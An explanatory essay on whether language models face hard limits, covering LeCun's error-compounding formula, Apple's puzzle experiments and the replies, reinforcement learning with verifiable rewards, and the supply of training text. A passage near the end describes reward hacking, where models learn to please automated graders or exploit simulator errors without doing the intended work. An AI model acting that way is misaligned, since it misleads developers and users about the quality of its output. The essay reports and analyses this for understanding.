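LeCun presented his argument about errors at a debate at New York University in March 2023. His formula for the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n, where e is the error rate per token. If e is 1 per cent, a 500-token answer has a 0.7 per cent chance of being correct. His slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In posts copied into *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page of notes, he granted that training could reduce e but said it could never remove the problem. He wanted models that do not generate text one token at a time.

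Even if his assumptions hold, the formula does not imply a fixed ceiling. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to give the longest task that a model completes with probability s when each step is right with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has about a 50 per cent chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99 per cent, 6,931. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model complete a task about ten times as long at the same success rate. GPT-5's result on the word lists would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps.

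The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that a transformer can look back over its own output, so the chance of an error depends on what it has already written. Many tokens are also easy or unimportant. If only 25 of the 500 tokens in an answer involve a real choice, and the model gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, the answer is right 78 per cent of the time.

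Dependence between errors can also make a model fail sooner than LeCun's formula predicts. Sinha's group ran a version of the addition task in which the model received one word per turn and replied with the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 turns. To find out why, the group replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100. Larger models handled a long history better, but errors in it still made them less accurate.

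*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in repetitive tasks. Accuracy was almost perfect on short sequences, but as sequences got longer it fell to zero faster than it would if errors were independent.

In Sinha's experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce correct answers rather than text that resembles what came before. It may also have helped that the models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns. Telling ordinary models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

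LeCun's formula also assumes that a model never repairs an error. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1 per cent of its steps and then has a 20 per cent chance at each step of fixing the mistake. Its chance of being on the right track levels off at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, however long it works. Without repairs, that chance would fall to 0.7 per cent after 500 steps. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observes that models do revise wrong answers in their written reasoning, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

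How much correcting errors helps depends on the task. A model can discard a bad idea in its chain of thought, but it can't take back an email it has sent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a new limit on long outputs, but the proof depends on a measure of quality under which later tokens can never undo an earlier error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra behind LeCun's formula and proposes to settle the matter by testing whether that formula or one with recoverable errors fits real systems better.

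### Apple's puzzles

The most widely discussed experiment on these limits came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is available.
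- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row change places by sliding or jumping forwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top block of any stack.

The researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle at each size, and a program checked every move. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, both kinds scored zero.

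The reasoning models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks. They mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how such models use extra computation.

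The solution to the Tower of Hanoi gets longer very quickly as disks are added. To move n disks, a solver must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and move the others back on top. Each new disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. The table applies LeCun's formula to these lengths, assuming the probability of getting each move right stays constant.

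| Disks | Moves | Right on 99% of moves | Right on 99.9% | Right on 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A solver that gets 99 per cent of moves right would complete the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, without error 73 per cent of the time. With eight disks, the puzzle takes 255 moves and the success rate falls to 8 per cent. A small, steady error rate would therefore produce an abrupt fall in success as disks are added.

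A steady error rate doesn't explain all the results that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves. The researchers suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data may have included few of them. If so, the cause is weak generalisation, and different training could change the result without a new architecture.

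### The replies to Apple

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely with Claude Opus. It argued that Apple had mistaken limits on output for limits on reasoning. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. Some models had also written that they were stopping to keep the answer short.

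Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. But he ran too few trials to estimate their success rate reliably. The program is also a standard exercise for beginners, so writing it shows that a model knows the method but doesn't show that it could work out an unfamiliar one.

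His most damaging criticism concerned River Crossing. Apple had tested puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve, and had counted every attempt as a failure. According to The Decoder, a Spanish team later repeated the experiment and found that models reliably solved even large River Crossing puzzles if they were solvable. The same models still struggled with some puzzles of moderate difficulty.

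Apple's researchers answered in November 2025 with a revised version of their paper, which dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They noted that the models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came about 40 or 50 moves into a 255-move solution, long before any token limit. Lawsen had conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and guessed that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That could explain why a model leaves its list of moves incomplete, but it doesn't explain illegal moves well.

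The revision also tested whether random sampling caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when the software always chose the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause of the errors.

Apple also found that models did no better when the prompt included a solution method. For the Tower of Hanoi, the method determines every move, so Sinha and colleagues think the models have the plan but make mistakes while carrying it out. For Checker Jumping, Apple's method is to try moves and back up when they fail. The model still has to search, so this result is weaker evidence that it can't follow instructions.

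Shojaee and colleagues did not allow programs because they wanted to test reasoning, as a teacher may forbid calculators in an exam. Gary Marcus sided with them in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), though he conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He argued that people invented computers to overcome such limits. But by that standard, a model that writes and runs the right program has also overcome them.

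### The same puzzles in 2026

Tests published in 2026 show progress, though the models date from 2025. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were much more reliable than the others on River Crossing. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro got furthest on Checker Jumping, where nearly every model failed by the fifth or sixth level. The paper reports results by level rather than by number of disks or checkers, so they don't show how far the collapse points have moved since Apple's test.

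Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, partly because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually as puzzles grow. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi gives the chance of success as p to the power 2^n − 1, which falls just as abruptly as disks are added. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence for their view. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube problems, yet it failed early in other puzzles.

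Blocks World, the fourth of Apple's puzzles, looks much easier for newer models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at it, and that the model's reasoning grows in proportion to the plan's complexity. The models Apple tested had cut their reasoning short as the puzzles became hard, so the newer result shows that this behaviour was not a permanent feature of transformers.

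A harness can solve much longer problems than a single model can. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. MAKER splits the task into single moves, prompts a language model several times for each one, and accepts an answer once it leads the others by enough votes.

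Voting can make errors rare enough for the system to finish a task this long. Suppose each call is right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and the system waits until one answer leads by four votes. Even if every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, the probability that the system accepts it at each step is 1 / (1 + 99^4), or about one in 96 million. The system would then complete all 1,048,575 moves without an error about 99 per cent of the time. Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes consistently, and few jobs divide into a million small steps that each have one right answer. But the system uses ordinary language models, so generating text token by token doesn't make compounding errors unavoidable.

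### Can a model stop making false statements?

Two further results concern hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that no language model can answer every question correctly. They number all possible models and a list of questions, then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

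The proof covers anything that computes, not just transformers, and that includes people if human thought is a kind of computation. It also gives no error rate, so a model that made one mistake in a trillion answers, on a question nobody would ever ask, would satisfy the theorem.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how often a base model will get certain facts wrong. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it only once in training has little basis for telling it from other plausible dates. If the model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the fraction of them that appear only once in that text. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

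These errors are avoidable, because a model can answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this answer by using benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. The researchers propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the minimum confidence at which a model should answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model with 80 per cent confidence would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and would score better by abstaining.

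Neither theorem compares models with people, who also forget facts and lose their place in long tasks. Models would hit a ceiling below human level only if their error rate stayed above the human rate on the same work, whatever developers did with training, written steps and checks. A 10-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so a person who slips once in 1,000 moves would finish it without a mistake only about a third of the time. That wouldn't show that the person can't reason, because they can notice the slip, go back and try again.

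## Does reinforcement learning add abilities that the training text did not give?

Much of the progress in reasoning since 2023 came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers rather than for imitating text. The sceptic in Patel's dialogue, *Will scaling work?*, claimed in 2023 that this training only brought out abilities a model already had. If that is still true, human text still limits what a model can do, and reinforcement learning only moves the model closer to that limit.

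### How a model learns from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers can be checked by a program, called the verifier. The verifier may compare a number with an answer key or run code against a set of tests. The model tries several approaches to a question and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains.

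The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version named group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

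If the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

Reinforcement learning makes a useful step more probable because the step appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, even though the reward doesn't show which steps helped.

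Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3 Base, without showing it any reasoning written by people. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and 16 answers to each, or 5.3 million answers in all. Training raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. (DeepSeek's first account in January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*, gave 71.0 per cent.) A majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7 per cent.

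The model's answers also grew longer during training. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. But it mixed English and Chinese and was poor at general writing. To make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training. R1 reached the 96th percentile on Codeforces, where GPT-4 had been below the 5th.

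Guo and colleagues chose this method because they thought human examples might limit what a model explores. But they also conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power can unlock it. The sceptic could accept that conclusion, since a rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent doesn't show whether training created the ability or uncovered it.

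### More attempts for the untrained model

One way to look for a hidden ability is to let the base model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt therefore has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

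Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of problems. They also tested programming and problems with images, where the starting models had already had some training after pretraining. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

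The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. Given many attempts at the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that its starting model had solved.

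Yue's group also tracked one 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on competition problems, and held back other problems from the same set for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
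| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 training steps, single-attempt accuracy rose equally on the problems the model was practising and on those it wasn't. After that, it rose another 16 points on the practised problems but only 3 on the others, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points.

A model can improve on average and still lose the ability to solve some problems. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 1 per cent of the time. If training raises the success rate to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises from 1 to 45 per cent. But pass@256 falls from about 92 to 50 per cent, because the trained model never solves the second problem. The base model overtakes the trained one at about 69 attempts.

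Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its good answers more often but gives it no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. On the only two problems they checked for this, the trained model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the likelier of the base model's own answers. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k, so a network of that size can have more ability than RLVR gave it. But distillation requires a better model to learn from, which the best model doesn't have.

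Even if Yue's group is right, training that only made occasional successes reliable could still improve a model a great deal. The base model solved 69 per cent of the held-back problems within 256 attempts, while the trained one solved 28 per cent on a single attempt. The researchers compared six versions of the algorithm, and all of them stayed more than 40 points short of the base model's 256-attempt score on these problems.

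### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time, and a base model that guesses well would do better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k therefore overstates base models' reasoning ability. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct.

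They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with RLVR. There were too many solutions for people to read, so a smaller DeepSeek model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue's group had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was widest for 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it had no advantage on Minerva. The researchers suggest this is because Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers, while the model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

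Wen's group also explains how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10 per cent of the time, and a fifth of the model's attempts are sound. If a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.64 above that and flawed ones 0.16 below, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. But in the group's own training run, even when the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of those answers still relied on faulty steps.

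Lucky guesses can't fully explain Yue's result, because Yue's group found the same reversal in programming, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each 7-billion-parameter model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six, though these samples are tiny. Wen's group has shown that the comparison on AIME depends on what counts as solving a problem, and that the trained models reason more soundly on recent problems.

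### Problems the starting model never solved

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of problem. Their method, ProRL, trains for much longer on a wider range of tasks and periodically resets the reference copy of the model, which limits how far the model can drift. They reported new patterns of reasoning, though Wen's group notes that Liu's team also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

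Four of the ProRL researchers then helped test that claim in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The team gave each model and its starting version the same number of attempts at each problem, usually between 1,024 and 16,384, and recorded which problems each solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
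| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. But the gains include some of the best evidence for new abilities, because the starting model had failed thousands of times on many of those problems. Only 9 of ProRL's 48 gains were in mathematics, and the rest were in areas such as logic puzzles and programming. In three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, the first version of ProRL kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested.

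More often, training made the model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach occasionally. On another set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL was right 96 per cent of the time on one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent on one attempt and its starting model 4 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, by 40 per cent to 30.

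Wu and colleagues argue that RLVR can extend what a model solves, but that in current practice the losses outweigh the gains. Their count of gained and lost problems has two weaknesses. First, ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not a base model and may already have had some of what reinforcement learning can add. Second, a model that fails a problem in all 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate as high as one in 2,700 on it, so some of the gained problems may already have been within reach.

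### Why training loses problems

A model gets no reward for a problem it never solves during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers will contain a success about 0.16 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, training on easy problems keeps rewarding the solutions the model already produces most often, and less common ones become rarer.

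*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this explanation. In an ordinary training run, some problems that the model had failed 256 times became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. The researchers then restricted the updates to problems with a particular success rate in eight attempts. When they used only problems with no successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Such problems can still teach a model if a later attempt succeeds. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and finds that most of the method's advantage comes from keeping those problems solvable. That evidence covers one family of models and two sets of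 mathematics problems, but together the two studies suggest that the losses come from how developers choose and weight problems rather than from learning from rewards itself.

Making a model's outputs more random after training doesn't restore what training removed. Yue's group raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems at large k. Wu's group found that the wording of some trained models' solutions became more varied, token by token, while their final answers became more alike.

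Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating worked solutions. Imitation maintained or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 41 per cent of problems when given one attempt at each, compared with 36 per cent for the model trained by imitation. With 256 attempts, the imitation model solved 67 per cent and the reinforcement learning model 55 per cent.

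Studies of the networks' internals show a similar contrast. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which of a transformer's attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, matter for solving mathematics problems. Training by imitation brought in many new heads that stayed active. GRPO activated a few at a time and dropped those that didn't raise the reward. The researchers conclude that GRPO mainly improves the use of pathways the model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that RLVR changes what a model outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

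In one small model with 1.5 billion parameters, most of the apparent gains were abilities it had before training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that the model appeared to solve only after training. The base model solved them on 23.5 per cent of attempts on average, and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mainly taught the model to format its answers properly, though longer training modestly improved its reasoning.

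The evidence on both sides comes from small models. Wen and colleagues say that cost has kept most studies of RLVR to models of up to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 670 billion. Size may matter because a larger base model succeeds at least occasionally on more problems, and so has more to learn from. Wen and colleagues also note that DeepSeek's method of training directly from a base model did not work well on a 32-billion-parameter model, whereas distillation did. We therefore can't infer from the small models how much reinforcement learning adds at the frontier.

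### What "already in the base model" can mean

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so with enough attempts, a base model could eventually produce any proof or program that fits its length limit. The claim that it already had an ability is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. Wu's group counts a problem as accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a stated threshold.

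If a base model gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of one half on average, it will write that exact proof about once in 10^301 attempts. Other correct proofs may be just as improbable. If reinforcement learning then makes the model write a correct proof half the time, the model has gained an ability by any practical standard.

Long problems make it even harder to tell a sharpened ability from a new one. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It completes the solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is below 1 per cent. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95 per cent per step, it completes the solution 36 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now solves a problem it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this steep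 drop in success over many steps a multiplicative barrier, and argues that models get past it by improving skills they already have.

This is close to what Patel's optimistic character predicted, that a model would learn from rare successes and then move on to harder tasks. It also limits what can be concluded from Yue's result. Yue's benchmarks consist mostly of problems that a small base model can solve within a few hundred attempts, so sharpening seems only to reduce the number of attempts needed. On a task with hundreds of dependent steps, the same improvement would determine whether the model can do it at all. But more reliable steps won't be enough if a solution needs an idea that the base model almost never produces.

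So the sceptic's 2023 claim holds up fairly well for short problems and small models. It is a much weaker argument for a ceiling on useful work, because someone who hires for a long task wants it finished and has no use for one success among 27,000 failures.

### What AlphaGo Zero had

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create abilities comes from outside language models. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players. It used no human games, so its skill can't have come from imitating people.

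AlphaGo Zero had an exact verifier in the rules of Go, which a computer can apply almost instantly to determine who has won. The system could therefore play as many games as its hardware allowed without a person judging them. Self-play also kept the games at a suitable difficulty, because the opponent was a copy of the system and improved as it did. Each side won about half the time, so the system always had successes to learn from, whereas a model has none when all 16 of its answers to a mathematics problem are wrong.

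Go also has far fewer options at each step than text does. A player chooses among at most 361 points on the board, so there are fewer than 10^26 sequences of ten moves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 sequences of ten tokens, and nearly all are nonsense. Yue and colleagues argue that without pretraining, a language model could hardly find any reward among these sequences. They say pretraining helps the model find some right answers but also keeps its attempts close to things people have written. Attempts that stray far from such text usually fail, and training makes them less probable.

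Patel's sceptic expected that training a model to reason would need a search like AlphaGo's, with the language model running again at every branch of a huge tree of possible thoughts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero instead wrote complete answers and learned from whether they were right, which takes much less compute. The sceptic overestimated the difficulty, at least for problems with an answer key.

### Rewards for work that no program can check

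Mathematics and code are unusual in having answers that a program can check, but even in programming, the check may be too slow. Guo's group did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long, and R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at those tasks.

For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek used a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers. The company trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had ranked. A model can exploit such scores more easily than it can exploit an answer key. Suppose a judge accepts 30 per cent of the model's polished but empty essays, but only 10 per cent of its attempts at substantial ones, because they are clumsy. The model then receives three times as much reward, on average, for an empty essay, so training will favour polish over substance. Learning to satisfy the grader without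 doing what the developers wanted is called reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues saw reward hacking when they trained on preference scores for too long, so they used the scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In that final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how much people might like a model's answers, rose from 62 to 88 per cent, while its AIME score rose only from 78 to 80. An automatic judge scores the answers on AlpacaEval, so some of that rise may come from learning what such judges prefer. Zvi Mowshowitz has complained that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing what an automated grader would reward, which suggests that the problem persists.

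Developers can also ask a model to check the reasoning in an answer, as Wen's group did to measure its results. This works best when checking is easier than solving, as it often is for a mathematical argument. Even there, repeated checks of the same solution sometimes disagreed, so the group used several verdicts. The criteria for judging a corporate strategy or a research plan are less clear, because people with the same information disagree about which strategies and plans are good.

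Guo's group expects machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate, however complex, and warns that progress may be slower elsewhere. The first prediction goes further than the evidence. A proof checker can verify a proof of a famous conjecture exactly, but it gives no reward until the model writes a correct proof. Developers therefore also need a series of easier problems, leading up to the hard one, that the model sometimes solves.

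### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed a broader source of training. As Yue and colleagues describe it, an agent would interact with an environment over a long period and learn from what happens. Most of the RLVR in these studies is much narrower, since the model writes one answer, is graded once and can't revise its work in response. Neither Yue's group nor Wen's tested the idea, but Yue's group thinks longer interaction could give models experiences unlike anything in their pretraining text, and Wen's group thinks learning from experience may be the next major advance as that text runs short.

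In principle, the environment could replace the verifier. A chemistry experiment shows whether a reaction worked, regardless of what anyone has written about it, and Guo's group suggests using real reagents to check a model's results. But experiments are slow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers, and if each had needed a one-day experiment, the training would have taken more than 14,000 years of laboratory time. Simulations are faster, but a model can learn to exploit their errors just as it exploits a reward model's.

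Real-world results can also be hard to interpret. When a business plan succeeds after three years, the outcome reflects thousands of decisions, other people's work and luck. AlphaGo Zero could learn which moves were good by playing millions more games from similar positions, but a company can't rerun those three years with a different plan.

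## Will progress stop when human text runs out?

Pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3 per cent, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning needs much less human text, but it starts from a pretrained model. Patel's Skeptic therefore expects language models to stall unless someone finds a substitute for human text.

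### How much text a larger model needs

Training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the N and D that give the lowest loss for a given C. They traced the best run at each level of compute, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and fitted their formula for the loss. With all three methods, they found that N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of C. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's ratio.

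Substituting N = D/20 gives D = √(20C/6), so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers commonly train small models on far more text to make them cheaper to run, which uses up the supply sooner.

In *Will scaling work?*, Skeptic claims that text is 100,000 times too scarce for a training run of 10^35 operations. By the rule, that run needs about 6 × 10^17 tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study for Epoch AI, first estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. The run would need 58,000 times that, so Skeptic's claim roughly fits the estimates available at the time. The 2024 revision of the study raised the estimate to 300 trillion tokens, which cuts the shortfall to about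 1,900-fold.

The target of 10^35 operations is doubtful. With that much compute, a scaled-up 2023 model could supposedly write a manuscript indistinguishable from a person's, but Skeptic admits that the curves behind this estimate are "handwavy". The estimate also assumes that all of the ability comes from pretraining. Such a run would face a shortage of compute as well as text. Villalobos's group expected training runs of 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028, and if compute then grew fourfold each year, it would not reach 10^35 until about 2038.

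### How much text exists

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At around four bytes per token, and allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens (95 per cent interval 130 to 2,100 trillion). They judged 10 to 40 per cent of web text good enough for training, then multiplied the usable amount by up to five because models can benefit from training on the same text several times. The result is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

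The estimate rose so much after 2022 for two reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than books and scientific papers, and including those pages increased the estimated stock fivefold. Accounting for training on the same text more than once increased it by a further factor of two to five.

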